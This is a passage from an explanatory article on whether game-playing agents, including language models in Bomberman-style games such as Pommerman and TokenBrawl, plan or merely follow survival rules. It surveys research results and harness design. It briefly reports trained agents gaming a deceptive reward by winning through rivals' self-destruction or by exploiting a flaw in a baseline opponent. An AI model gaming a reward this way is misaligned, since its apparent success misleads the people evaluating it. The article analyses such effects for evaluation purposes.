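# Reacting or planning: how to tell strategy from default survival behaviour when language models play bomb-placing games

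## What is a bomb-placing game, and what would count as planning in it?

In a bomb-placing game, players move through a maze laid out on a grid, drop bombs that explode after a delay, and try to be the last one alive. A blast kills anyone it touches, including the player who placed the bomb. The best-known example is Bomberman, which the Japanese company Hudson Soft released in 1983 and later turned into a multiplayer series. Artificial intelligence researchers use such games to study how programs act among rivals. A language model can play too, if code describes the board to it, usually as text, and carries out the action it returns. A model set up this way is called a language-model agent.

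Rivals in bomb-placing games often blow themselves up, so an agent that only dodges can outlive them all and look like a strategist. The final result is therefore not enough to show whether the agent was reacting or planning. Before looking for further evidence, we need a clear idea of what planning would be in a game like this.

### The rules of Pommerman

Most of the research uses Pommerman, an open-source remake of Bomberman that Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pommerman*. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board, which the program generates randomly for each game. Each cell is an open passage, a rigid wall that can't be destroyed, or a wooden wall that a bomb can destroy. At each step, all four agents simultaneously choose one of six actions: stay, move up, down, left or right, or lay a bomb. If two agents try to enter the same cell, both stay where they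 are, according to the developers' notes in Pommerman's *Getting Started*.

An agent starts with one bomb and gets it back once it has exploded. The fuse lasts ten steps. The flames form a cross, which at the start of the game covers the bomb's cell and one cell in each direction, as Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*. They burn for two steps. Walls stop them, so an agent can shelter round a corner. The flames also set off any other bomb they touch, however much time it had left. Bombs block movement too. An agent can stand on a bomb it has just laid, but it cannot step back onto the bomb after leaving it.

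Half of the wooden walls hide a power-up. One kind lets the agent have one more bomb on the board at once, another extends its blasts by one cell, and a third lets it kick bombs, which slide until they hit something.

In free-for-all mode, each agent plays alone, sees the whole board, and wins by being the last alive. In team mode, two agents play against two, and each sees only the cells around it. In another variant, teammates can also send each other two words per step by radio, from a vocabulary of eight. A game can last up to 800 steps. The environment is still in use. In Softmax's *Pommerman*, a league for AI policies running in 2026, two teams of two compete, and the outer rings of the board turn into solid wall partway through, which forces a fight in the middle.

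The ten-step fuse makes the game a test of foresight. Laying a bomb has no immediate effect on anyone, and whether it was a good idea depends on where everyone is standing ten steps later. A search of fewer than ten steps therefore doesn't reach the explosion, as Osogami and Takahashi (2019) point out in *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*. Searching all ten steps by brute force is infeasible, because four players with six actions each produce 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations per step, and *Know your Enemy* (2023) puts the total for ten steps at about 1.34 × 10³¹ states.

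*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates how likely an agent is to kill itself if it lays one bomb and then moves at random until the bomb explodes. The probability is roughly 40 per cent from the four corners of a typical starting board, and 16 per cent on an empty board, which is the safest case. In the worst case, the agent is in a narrow corridor with a long-blast bomb and has nine moves left, with five options at each. Only one of the 5⁹ possible sequences, nearly two million, leads to safety. Laying a bomb there commits the player to that sequence, so a player should do it only if it can foresee the moves.

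### Policies, heuristics and escape sets

A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Sutton and Barto note in the *Introduction* chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward) that a policy may be a simple lookup table or may involve a long search. The same holds for language models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines an agent as a function from its history of calls and observations to its next call, and that history excludes any intermediate work inside the model. A model that writes three pages of reasoning before each move is therefore the same kind of object as a model that answers at once, if we look only at the moves they make.

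A *reactive policy* chooses an action from the present situation without working out the later consequences of the alternatives. A *planning policy* compares those consequences before choosing, so it needs a model of the game, meaning a way to predict what the board will look like after a given move.

A *default survival heuristic* is a simple rule that keeps a player alive whatever the opponent intends, such as leaving any cell that a blast will reach. A player's *escape set* is the set of safe cells that the player can reach before a bomb explodes. A *trapping bomb* is one that leaves an opponent with an empty escape set.

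### One position, three calculations

The grid below shows a corner of a board mid-game. A # marks a rigid wall and a dot marks an open cell. A is the agent, B is its opponent, and o is a bomb that will explode in four steps. All blasts reach one cell, and no player can kick bombs.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6
a    #  #  #  #  #  #
b    #  B  A  .  .  #
c    #  #  o  #  #  #
d    #  #  .  .  .  #
e    #  #  #  #  #  #
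```

**(a) Leaving the threatened cell.** A is standing on b3, and the bomb on c3 will send flames to b3 and d3. The rule "if flames will reach your cell, go to one that they will not reach" moves A to b4, its only free neighbour, which is round the corner from the bomb. A only has to compute the cross of flames for each bomb already on the board and check whether its own cell and the neighbouring ones lie inside it. It can ignore B and its own later moves.

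**(b) Checking one's own way out.** Suppose A considers laying a bomb on b3 before it leaves. It now has to reason about a bomb that does not exist yet. That bomb's flames would cover b2, b3, b4 and c3, so b4 would no longer be a refuge and A would have to reach b5, two moves away. A new fuse lasts ten steps, but the old bomb's flames will reach b3 and set off the new bomb after four. Laying the bomb takes one step and walking to b5 takes two, so A arrives with one step to spare. Its escape set contains one cell, b5, and the placement is safe. If the old bomb had only two steps left, or if there were a wall on b5, the set would be empty and the placement would kill A.

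Gao and colleagues turned this kind of check into an algorithm. For each possible action, it finds the fewest steps from the resulting cell to a safe one, and discards the action if the shortest fuse threatening the resulting cell leaves too little time to take them. This takes little computation, since the work grows only with the square of the board's width. The algorithm treats bombs and opponents as stationary.

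**(c) Closing the opponent's way out.** A runs the same calculation from B's cell. B has walls on three sides and A on the fourth. Once A has laid its bomb and walked off, the bomb blocks b3, so B can occupy only b2, which the flames will cover. B's escape set is empty, so this is a trapping bomb. A would also survive by retreating to b4 without laying a bomb, but so would B, because the blast from c3 does not turn the corner into b2. To choose the bomb in order to trap B, A has to work out both players' escape sets for each action and prefer the action that leaves B's set empty but not its own.

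Real positions are seldom this simple, because in the open, whether a player can reach a cell depends on what the others do in the meantime. In *Pow-Wow*, a study of people playing Pommerman in pairs against search programs, Yoneda, Walter and Naradowsky (2020) saw both humans and programs exploit the bounce rule. They kept stepping towards the cell their victim was trying to enter, so the game cancelled both moves until the bomb went off, even though the map showed a way out. An escape set therefore always depends on some assumption about the other players. Osogami and Takahashi account for this with a graded measure, "survivability", which their agents estimate for each player. One version counts the combinations of time and cell from which the player can still live to the end of an imagined sequence. In a fight, the agent then picks, roughly, the action that makes its own side's survivability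 high in proportion to its opponents'. An empty escape set is the extreme case, where the opponent's count is zero.

A could have placed the bomb on b3 without making the third calculation. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) describes the benchmark opponent that comes with Pommerman as laying bombs when it is near an enemy. A player that followed this rule and also checked its own escape route would make the same move here without considering whether B could get away, and would still make it if B had an open corridor behind it.

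### A range, and plans that have become reflexes

The check in (b) has features of both reacting and planning. It is a survival heuristic, since it keeps the player alive and ignores the opponent's intentions, but it also looks one bomb ahead and compares what would happen with the current board. Reacting and planning are better seen as the ends of a range, along which policies differ in how many steps they look ahead, how many alternatives they compare, and whether they take other players' options into account. Sutton and Barto similarly arrange the methods in their textbook partly by depth, from a single step to an exhaustive search to the end of the game, with searches of limited depth in between.

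Osogami and Takahashi's own agents compare alternative actions for one step only, then follow a single fixed scenario for at least ten more steps, long enough for a new bomb to explode. In that scenario, an opponent may spread into several cells at once, which is illegal in the game but a quick way to be cautious. By the definition above, this is planning, though of a narrow kind. For any agent, it is more useful to ask how far ahead it looks and which alternatives it compares than whether it plans.

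In work on language models, "reactive" and "planning" can also refer to the amount of computation. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, call an agent reactive if it must answer within a fixed budget of text at each step, and planning if it may keep reasoning while the game moves on. They tested both kinds with DeepSeek models on Freeway, Snake and Overcooked, none of which involves bombs. As the games became harder, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, where the maximum is 1. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and could not avoid a collision three steps later. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure increased, because it carried out plans made for a board that had since changed. The budget is at best a rough guide to where a policy lies on the range from reacting to planning,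 because even a short answer may contain some lookahead and a long one may contain none.

A reflex can also be the stored result of earlier planning. Kartal and colleagues trained a neural network on a two-player, 8 by 8 version of Pommerman. During training, a search program played some of the games, simulating possible continuations before each move, and the network learned to imitate its choices while also learning from rewards. The trained network chooses each move in a single pass, without search, but if that move avoids a blast, the searches run during training may be part of the reason. Similarly, a language model could have learned from text in which people had already worked out when a bomb is safe. Its policy would then be reactive during play, even though earlier planning had helped shape it.

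It is also not obvious that skilled play requires planning by anyone, at any time. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) built a program that engaged in what they called "apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of the world. It played Pengo, an arcade game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. As Spector explains in *Situated Activity*, both sides can kick the blocks to make them slide, which makes the game similar to Bomberman with the kicking power-up. Chapman later argued in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are not necessary for activity, and not necessarily useful either. He was answering Matthew Ginsberg, who had attacked "universal plans", which fix a response to every situation in advance. Both men can be right here, because storing a response to everything may be a poor way to build an agent in general but may still be enough for a corner of a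 small board.

Planning in such a game requires calculating how the board will change. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the formal rules of a two-player Bomberman and the moves of both players, and asked for the resulting state. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the next state exactly right in 95 per cent of cases and, starting from the opening position, got the state after five steps right every time. Llama 3.3 70B was right in 35 per cent of cases for one step and in none for five. When meaningless labels replaced the names in the rules, Gemini's five-step figure dropped to 65 per cent, so its accuracy depended partly on familiar words. When it had to choose five legal moves itself and give the resulting state, it succeeded in 70 per cent of cases. Stronger models have appeared since, and five steps is only half the length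 of a Pommerman fuse. Still, the best of these models could already predict the board well enough for some planning, though they might not do so when asked simply for a move.

### Good, planned and intended

The project's own page, MultiAgentLearning's *Playground*, advertises free-for-all Pommerman as a test of "planning, tactics, and cunning". The phrase does not distinguish between whether the play is good, whether it is planned, and whether it is intended, though these questions can have different answers.

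Play is judged *good* by its results, or by how a move compares with the alternatives. It can be good without a plan. Gao and colleagues call the reward for winning in Pommerman "deceptive" because the winner often gets it when the opponents accidentally kill themselves. A planned move can also be bad. An agent may carefully compare two futures but predict one of them wrongly, for example by forgetting in the position above that the old bomb will set off the new one.

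A *planned* move can have results the agent did not *intend*, because planning concerns how the agent chose the move and intention concerns what it was trying to bring about. Suppose the wall on a3 were wooden and A wanted the power-up behind it. A bomb on b3 would break that wall. A could compare its options, check that it can reach b5, lay the bomb and walk away, all without considering B. The move would be good and planned, and B would die just as if A had set out to kill it. The board alone clearly does not show whether A intended B's death, and theories of intention differ on what else is needed to establish that.

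Anyone who mistakes a lucky or reflexive win for a deliberate kill will call the model ruthless and expect it to scheme in other settings, even though it had no plan to carry over. The opposite mistake, dismissing a planned trap as a reflex, means missing a disposition that may reappear wherever the model has rivals and time to think.

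## How far can a player get on survival rules alone?

Pommerman comes with an opponent called SimpleAgent, which follows a few hand-written rules. Anyone can read those rules to see whether SimpleAgent plans, so it can serve as a *baseline policy*, a simple known policy whose play we compare with an agent's. If SimpleAgent or an even simpler policy would have done as well in the agent's place, the agent's results are not evidence of strategy.

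The matches described below date from 2018 to 2022, and the players were hand-written rules, trained neural networks and search programs, not language models. The matches show how much it took to win these games at the time, but newer systems may be able to do more.

### What SimpleAgent does

Perez-Liebana, Gaina and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Statistical Forward Planning Methods in Pommerman*, rebuilt SimpleAgent in Java and listed its rules in order. At each step, the program measures how far away everything within ten moves is, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Then it acts on the first of these rules that applies:

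1. If a bomb threatens it, try to escape.
2. If an enemy is in a neighbouring cell, lay a bomb.
3. If an enemy is within three steps or a power-up within two, move towards it.
4. If there is a wooden wall in a neighbouring cell, lay a bomb.
5. Otherwise, move at random to a cell it has not visited recently.

The first rule is a default survival heuristic. SimpleAgent is a reactive policy because its path search uses only the current board, and none of its rules accounts for what an enemy will do next or whether the enemy could escape the bomb. Yet rules 2 and 3 together make SimpleAgent follow an enemy and place a bomb on reaching it, which a spectator could easily mistake for a planned attack.

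One SimpleAgent playing against three others wins about 20 per cent of free-for-all games, according to Resnick and colleagues. This is less than an even 25 per cent share because the four often draw. *A Hybrid Search Agent in Pommerman* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2018) reports 21.67 per cent. In *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (Boney, Ilin and colleagues, 2020), the SimpleAgent won 19.2 per cent of 400 games, drew 23.4 per cent and lost 57.4 per cent. An agent that wins a quarter of its games against three SimpleAgents is therefore doing slightly better than a fourth SimpleAgent would.

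### Winning because the others blow themselves up

In reinforcement learning, a network becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before a reward. Pommerman gives its reward only at the end of the game, which may be hundreds of steps after the decisive move. Kartal and colleagues also note that the reward is deceptive because opponents so often kill themselves. If an agent walks up and down a corridor all game while its three rivals blow themselves up, it gets the full reward for winning, and training strengthens its habit of walking up and down.

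Team games make this worse because both teammates get the same reward. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which one agent kills an opponent and then itself, and its teammate kills the other opponent. Both are rewarded, so training may reinforce the suicide too. A teammate that hides throughout also gets the reward, and the game does not report whose bomb killed whom. An observer who infers skill from wins can likewise mistake suicide or hiding for skill.

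SimpleAgent is especially easy to beat without laying bombs. Gao and colleagues had little difficulty training a network that wins against it and never lays one. The network blocks SimpleAgent diagonally, so that SimpleAgent gets stuck on its own bomb and dies. The learned policy exploits one flaw in SimpleAgent's rules and does not work against other kinds of opponent, although it looks like a clever trap.

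To prevent such false successes, the Skynet team trained its networks against opponents that cannot kill themselves. One was StaticAgent, which never moves. Another was SmartRandomNoBomb, which never lays a bomb and picks at random among the moves that a safety filter allows. The filter was an early version of the escape check described in the last section. The networks won around 70 per cent of team games against StaticAgents. They never won as many as 20 per cent against SmartRandomNoBomb, and nearly all the other games were draws.

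Two SmartRandomNoBomb agents, which move at random with a safety filter, held out in about four games out of five against a pair of networks that were training specifically to kill them. One of those networks went on to finish second among the learning agents at the 2018 competition held at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The random movers can win only if their opponents blow themselves up, which happens often in Pommerman. A useful check before crediting an agent with strategy is therefore to put SmartRandomNoBomb in its place against the same rivals and count how often it wins.

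### Why learning agents stop laying bombs

An agent has to lay bombs to break through the wooden walls and to kill opponents that don't kill themselves. But Resnick and colleagues report that laying bombs is highly correlated with losing. This is because a player that moves at random after laying a bomb has about a 40 per cent chance of dying from it, as described in the last section. Gao and colleagues' study of exploration extends this risk to a whole game. If each bomb kills its owner with probability x, the chance of dying by the kth bomb is 1 − (1 − x)^k. A player may well need eight bombs to reach its enemies, and with x = 0.4 its chance of dying on the way is 98 per cent. With the 16 per cent risk of an empty board, it would still be 75 per cent.

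A player gets no reward for surviving all eight bombs, because the reward comes only when every opponent is dead. In the early games a network learns from, laying bombs mostly leads to death, while not laying them leads to a draw or sometimes an unearned win. Networks therefore often learn never to lay bombs. Resnick and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy only make it worse, although a very different policy would be better.

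Gao and colleagues tested how serious the problem is by training networks against opponents that never moved. The network only had to blast through the wood, walk up to the opponents and bomb them. Without help, its success rate was still zero after five days of training, which covered 5,000 rounds of 80 games each. It learned the task when the researchers added their escape check.

They then tested the finished networks against SimpleAgent. In three trials of 100 free-for-all games each, a network playing against three SimpleAgents won 43, 40 and 42 games, about twice SimpleAgent's own rate. In team games, a pair of networks won 69, 65 and 76 out of 100. These networks had trained only against opponents that stood still, so they could not have learned how an opponent reacts to a bomb. Staying alive, approaching opponents and bombing them was enough to double SimpleAgent's win rate. Beating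 SimpleAgent is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a player is using strategy.

The Skynet team built a stronger baseline, CautiousAgent, by altering SimpleAgent so that it lays a bomb only if the bomb is certain to kill an opponent. Skynet won 70 per cent of its games against a team of SimpleAgents but only about 10 per cent against a team of CautiousAgents, with many draws. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better attacks and how much from laying fewer bombs, because the rule makes CautiousAgent check that its victim's escape set is empty and also stops it from laying most of the bombs that used to kill it.

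### What trained networks learned, and in what order

The best learning agent at the 2018 competition was Navocado, which Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*. It was trained in four stages. In the first, it learned to hide from explosions and pick up power-ups already visible. In the second, the researchers added a reward for power-ups, and the agent began to blow up wooden walls to find them. In the third, they trained two networks together as a team. Games became much longer, and the agents got better at escaping. In the fourth, they let the agents kick bombs. The agents attacked more, and the average game fell from about 500 steps to 400.

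Peng and colleagues observed that the agents learned to escape bombs right at the start and picked up other skills much more slowly. This suggests that survival is easier to learn than attack, but the training schedule also favoured that order. The researchers chose when to reward power-ups and when to allow kicking. They also set the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a future reward counts. With a factor of 0.9, a reward loses half its value in about 7 steps, and with 0.99 in about 68. They started at 0.5, which halves the value at every step. A new bomb explodes after ten steps, so a reward from the explosion counted for only about a thousandth of its full value, and the agents could hardly learn anything but reflexes at first. The researchers raised the factor gradually and found that low values favoured reactive skills such as escaping, while high values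 favoured skills such as finding the way to a power-up.

An agent that did not learn to lay bombs next to wooden walls in the early stages never learned to do so later, even when the researchers reset the discount factor to its original value. It could still learn to kick bombs or lure an opponent into a blast. An agent can therefore have an advanced-looking trick without the simpler abilities one would expect it to depend on.

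Navocado's network only outputs a destination. Ordinary code then finds the shortest path there with Dijkstra's algorithm, which is why Navocado's routes to power-ups look planned.

Navocado kicked its opponents' bombs more readily than its own, often back towards the opponent. Peng and colleagues suggest that the agent may intend to put the opponent's bomb "in the right place". Resnick and colleagues report that other trained agents laid bombs and then kicked them at opponents with great success, which they write that not even novice humans attempt.

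Neither behaviour is enough to show planning. A kicked bomb slides in the direction the player was moving, so an agent could produce the same kicks by walking into any bomb that lies in a straight line between it and an enemy. This rule needs only the present board, and the network could have learned it from rewards over many games. The timing of the kicks would be better evidence. The bomb slides one cell per step, so if the enemy is six cells away and the fuse has two steps left, the bomb will explode well short of the enemy. An agent that predicts the explosion should not kick in that position but should kick when the fuse is longer, whereas an agent following the simple rule would kick in both cases. The strategy's novelty to human players does not show planning either, since trial and error can find a new move without predicting anything.

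### Programs that certainly plan

Some agents certainly plan, because their code simulates future moves and compares the results. Perez-Liebana and colleagues tested two of these. The first uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. It tries out moves, plays on at random for a while, scores the resulting position, and spends more time on the moves that have scored well so far. The second uses a rolling-horizon evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a sequence of moves, changes some of them at random, keeps the new sequence if it scores better, and repeats this until its time is up. It then plays the first move of the best sequence and begins again at the next step. Both programs looked 12 moves ahead, long enough for a newly placed bomb to explode, and both simulated opponents as moving at random.

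Boney and colleagues built a variant of tree search that always follows each line of play to a depth of 20 moves. They then trained a network to imitate its choices without any search. The table shows how these players did in free-for-all games against three SimpleAgents. Perez-Liebana and colleagues instead used three copies of their Java version of SimpleAgent. The figures for the network trained on motionless opponents are averages over its three trials.

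| Player | Wins | Draws | Losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | 19.2% | 23.4% | 57.4% | Boney and colleagues |
| Network imitating a planner | 23.3% | 22.5% | 54.2% | Boney and colleagues |
| Rolling-horizon evolution | 33.0% | 22.0% | 45.0% | Perez-Liebana and colleagues |
| Network trained on motionless opponents | 41.7% | 13.7% | 44.7% | Gao and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 46.5% | 42.0% | 11.5% | Perez-Liebana and colleagues |
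| Fixed-depth tree search | 51.3% | 29.0% | 18.2% | Boney and colleagues |

The set-ups differ, so small differences in win rate mean little. Still, win rate clearly does not rise consistently with how much a player plans. The network that had never met a moving opponent won more often than the evolutionary planner and nearly as often as Monte Carlo tree search. Loss rates separate the players better, since Monte Carlo tree search lost about a quarter as often as that network. The imitating network did far worse than the planner it copied, although it had trained on only 500 games and, unlike the planner, could not see hidden power-ups.

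Looking ahead too little can be worse than not looking ahead at all. Perez-Liebana and colleagues also tested a program that simulates each of its six actions for one step and picks the one with the best result. This is planning by the definition in the last section, but one step is too short for any new bomb to explode. Playing against the SimpleAgent copy and the two stronger planners, with the whole board visible, the program won none of its 200 games and lost 96.5 per cent. The SimpleAgent copy won 1.5 per cent and lost 66.5 per cent.

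Good rules could also beat a search that was short of time. Zhou and colleagues wrote an improved rule-based agent that lays a bomb only if it can reach a safe place with at least two open cells next to it. They ran it and several search agents from the same starting boards against three SimpleAgents, then compared the agents in pairs, counting only the games that one won and the other did not. The rule-based agent won 64 per cent of these games when compared with Monte Carlo tree search, but only 36 per cent when compared with the best of the simpler searches. Their version of the game ran so slowly that a search could simulate very little in the 100 milliseconds allowed per move.

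Agents that used search clearly won the 2018 competition. Osogami and Takahashi, whose agents came first and third, later ran 1,000 games between each pair of the top five teams. The three teams that used search won 87.1 per cent of their games against the two that used trained networks, and lost 2.7 per cent. One of their teams beat a team of SimpleAgents in 997 games out of 1,000, and still won 92.6 per cent with its cautious assumptions about opponents switched off. When this weakened version was the opponent instead, the cautious version won 77.8 per cent of games, while an equally weakened team won 36.9 per cent. SimpleAgent is so easy to beat that win rates against it barely reflect a large difference in the quality of planning.

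Programs that plan also make moves that look unplanned. Panwar, Chatterjee and Dube (2021) combined tree search with evolution in *A Fast Evolutionary adaptation for MCTS in Pommerman*, and their agent sometimes laid a bomb and then walked into a dead end beside it. In another Bomberman game, a tree-search agent laid bombs whenever this seemed safe, even when they served no clear purpose, and its developers could not fix this. A pointless bomb or a suicide is therefore poor evidence that an agent does not plan.

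### A planner built around survival

That other game is Hypersonic, a version of Bomberman for two to four programs on the competitive coding site CodinGame. *Developing a Successful Bomberman Agent* (Kowalczyk, Kowalski and colleagues, 2022) describes three agents for it, one using tree search, one rolling-horizon evolution and one beam search. Beam search looks ahead one turn at a time, scoring every position it reaches and keeping only the best few hundred, so it can look further ahead in the same time. In two-player matches, the beam-search agent won 96.6 per cent of games against tree search and 99 per cent against evolution. It reached first place among about 2,300 programs on the site.

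Much of this agent's code is about staying alive. For a given position, it simulates the next eight turns, the length of a Hypersonic fuse, to check whether it can survive if nobody lays another bomb, and it discards any first move that fails this check. If some first move leads to an enemy's death, it discards all the others. Kowalczyk and colleagues tested versions of the agent against a basic version without these features. Two basic versions playing each other won 19 per cent of games each and drew the rest. With the first-move checks, the agent won 45 per cent and lost 29.2 per cent. When it instead predicted its opponents' moves by running the same search from their side, it won 44.8 per cent and lost only 19.6 per cent. With both features and a rule to keep the positions it considers varied, it won 57.6 per cent. Checking survival throughout the search as well raised this to 59.4 per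 cent, too small a gain to be sure of after 500 games, though the developers found it more useful on the public site.

An agent can therefore survive by planning as well as by following fixed rules. When this agent steps out of a blast, it makes the same move as SimpleAgent following its first rule, but it chooses that move by simulating eight turns, so we can learn very little about how an agent chose to dodge just by watching it dodge.

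### When doing nothing is the best move

If rivals tend to kill themselves, a good planner may decide to wait. Suppose that one rival is left and that the agent can dodge any bomb as long as it does not attack. If it waits, the rival blows itself up before time runs out with probability s, and otherwise the game is a draw. If it attacks, it wins with probability a, dies with probability d, and draws in the remaining cases. Let a win count as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as v. The expected scores are then

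waiting: s + (1 − s)v

attacking: a + (1 − a − d)v

If a draw is worth no more than a loss, v is 0 and the agent should wait only if s is greater than a. If a draw is worth half a win, the agent should wait whenever s + d is greater than a, because the risk of dying in an attack then counts in favour of waiting. For example, a rival might destroy itself 60 per cent of the time, while an attack wins 70 per cent of the time and kills the attacker 20 per cent of the time. Attacking is then better under the first rule, by 0.7 to 0.6, but waiting is better under the second, by 0.8 to 0.75. Whether a planner should attack this rival therefore depends on how the tournament scores draws.

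Researchers have used both rules. Kartal and colleagues scored a draw as −1, the same as a loss, whereas Gao and colleagues, in the exploration study, scored it as 0, halfway between a loss and a win. Passivity can also be a failure, even in a program that plans. Kartal and colleagues let a tree-search program play against an opponent that never moved, so s was zero and waiting gained it nothing. The program seldom killed itself, but it often failed to kill the opponent, so it drew far too many games.

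Draws are also common when planners play each other. Perez-Liebana and colleagues ran free-for-all games between two tree-search agents and two evolutionary ones, with the whole board visible. Each tree-search agent drew about 84 per cent of its games and won 1 per cent. The organisers of the 2018 NeurIPS competition tried to prevent such stalemates by replaying drawn games. If the replay was also drawn, they used a board whose outer cells turn into walls during play, so that an agent could not stay in a corner for ever.

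Hypersonic breaks ties by counting the boxes that each player has destroyed. While boxes remain, a player has to bomb them as well as dodge, or it falls behind. Once the boxes are gone, the count is fixed and the game ends 20 turns later. Most of the top programs then become passive, which makes sense for whoever is ahead. The tie-break also applies when all the remaining players die at once, so Kowalczyk and colleagues programmed their agent to blow itself up together with its last opponent whenever that guarantees a win.

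## When a language model plays, which decisions are its own?

Developers call the code between a language model and a game the *harness*. It describes the board to the model and carries out the model's replies. It may also check that moves are legal, find routes, and choose a move when the model is late. Good play may therefore come from the model, the harness or both, and the replay can look the same in each case.

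### One decision in TokenBrawl

In April, sunandsurf (2026) announced TokenBrawl in *A Bomberman-style 1v1 game where LLMs compete in real time*. Two language models destroy bricks and try to bomb each other. The developer wanted a trade-off between speed and quality of reasoning, so that small models would make more moves and large models would make fewer but better ones. The harness describes the board in text because sunandsurf considers models still too slow and inaccurate with images.

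Suppose a bomb is about to explode near one of the players. The harness describes the board in text, listing the threats and the time left on each bomb. The model replies in JSON, a machine-readable format, with its move and a short "reasoning" field, which may or may not reflect how it chose. Code then finds a path, and the game engine moves the character along it. On screen, the character turns away from the bomb, weaves between the bricks and stops round a corner just before the blast.

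Most of this apparent foresight came from code. The harness identified the danger and supplied the countdown, so the model didn't have to compare its own cell with the cross of flames. The pathfinding code chose the individual steps, much as it did for Navocado, the trained network that only outputs a destination. The model prioritised escaping over its other options.

The model has to decide more for itself when it lays a bomb. A list of current threats cannot include a bomb that does not exist yet, so the model has to work out whether it could escape the blast and whether its opponent could. If the list gives only each bomb's own timer, the model also has to work out when one bomb will set off another early. These are the decisions to examine for signs of planning, unless the harness makes them too. If a harness silently rejected bombs that the model could not escape, the model would appear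 to avoid laying them even if it often tried to.

TokenBrawl scores players by the bricks they destroy, so, as in Hypersonic, a player that only dodges falls behind any opponent that lays bombs. A player could still score highly without considering its opponent, by following a short list of rules: bomb the nearest brick, walk to safety and repeat.

sunandsurf's code is public but comes without a documented method for comparing models, and there appears to be no controlled study of language models choosing their own moves against opponents in a bomb-placing game. The nearest work has models write programs that then play. When Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried this with Pommerman in *CATArena*, almost all the programs were ineffective, and some just stood still. Muhtasham (2026) proposed a similar contest for another Bomberman-style game in *Add Bomberland arena*. In such contests the model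 does all its thinking before the game starts, and anyone can read the resulting program, as with SimpleAgent. For models that have to think during play, the evidence comes from other games.

### What happens while the model is thinking

When a game keeps running while a model thinks, the model has less time left to move. In the position from the first section, A stands on b3 and a bomb will explode in four steps. Moving round the corner to b4 takes one step, so A can think for three steps and still survive. Trapping B takes three steps, one to lay the bomb and two to reach b5, which leaves only one for thinking. A model that needs two steps to reply can therefore still dodge, but it can no longer set the trap safely. Even if it has worked out the trap, its best remaining move is the one that a simple survival rule would make. A model that needs four steps to reply dies before it can move.

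Wen and colleagues measured this effect in the tests described in the first section. In their test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game advances each time the model has written a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce one at a time. If no action is ready, the harness applies a default, which is to keep going in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked.

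Besides the reactive and planning agents, the researchers tested AgileThinker, a combined agent that runs two models in parallel. One model reasons without interruption. The other takes the latest board and the first model's unfinished reasoning as input and picks a move before the step ends.

The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, while AgileThinker's fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the planning agent correctly worked out that going for the nearest food would end in a collision. But it was still thinking about the first board when the third step came, so the default action moved the snake. The planning agent also did worse than AgileThinker on a real clock that allowed six minutes per step, scoring 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and zero in Overcooked, against 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 for AgileThinker.

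When Wen and colleagues cut off the thinking of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, once it reached its budget and forced it to answer, it usually did nothing. It scored 0.01, while DeepSeek V3, which was not trained in long reasoning, scored 0.39. A planner that runs out of time may therefore end up taking whatever default action its harness provides.

Slowness can also lower a score without making any single decision worse. *OmniGameArena* (2026) compared agents with and without their thinking time counted on the match clock. When it was counted, GPT-5.5 completed about 8 actions per episode in one game instead of 43, but its score per action hardly changed. Delay even helped in a task where the agent could survive by staying almost still. Laying bombs is dangerous, so in a bomb-placing game a model too slow to lay any might outlive a faster one and look cautious.

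The benefit of more reasoning varies by game and model. *LOLPlay* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 25 per cent of its League of Legends tasks at low reasoning effort and 16.7 per cent at high effort. At low effort it replied in about 7 seconds instead of 17, so it could respond to changes sooner. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches between models in the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. OpenAI's Codex agent running an Astra model won all 18 of its games at the highest effort but only 14 of 18 at low effort, although it acted about twice as often at low effort. An older model, 5.6 Sol, won 11 games at the highest effort and 12 at low effort, which is no real difference.

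Swerdlow also observed that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models sometimes did the same, though they generally took more account of the time they lost by thinking. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 wrote 11,138 tokens of reasoning but issued only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit.

Codex often sent a single worker to harass the enemy base. This worked surprisingly well, because the opposing agents spent dozens of seconds thinking about the worker instead of doing anything else. In a bomb-placing game, an agent might likewise beat a slow thinker by dropping bombs near it, with no plan to trap it. Such a kill is better evidence of the victim's slowness than of the attacker's strategy.

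### When the stronger model loses

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared two models on the same tasks, both with the game paused during each reply and with it running. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, and they reserved 60 of the tasks for the final tests. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per reply in the running games. The other model, Jev, took about half a second. Jev is a *decision model*, which receives a description of a situation and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer (see the example in *System1-Arena*, 2026).

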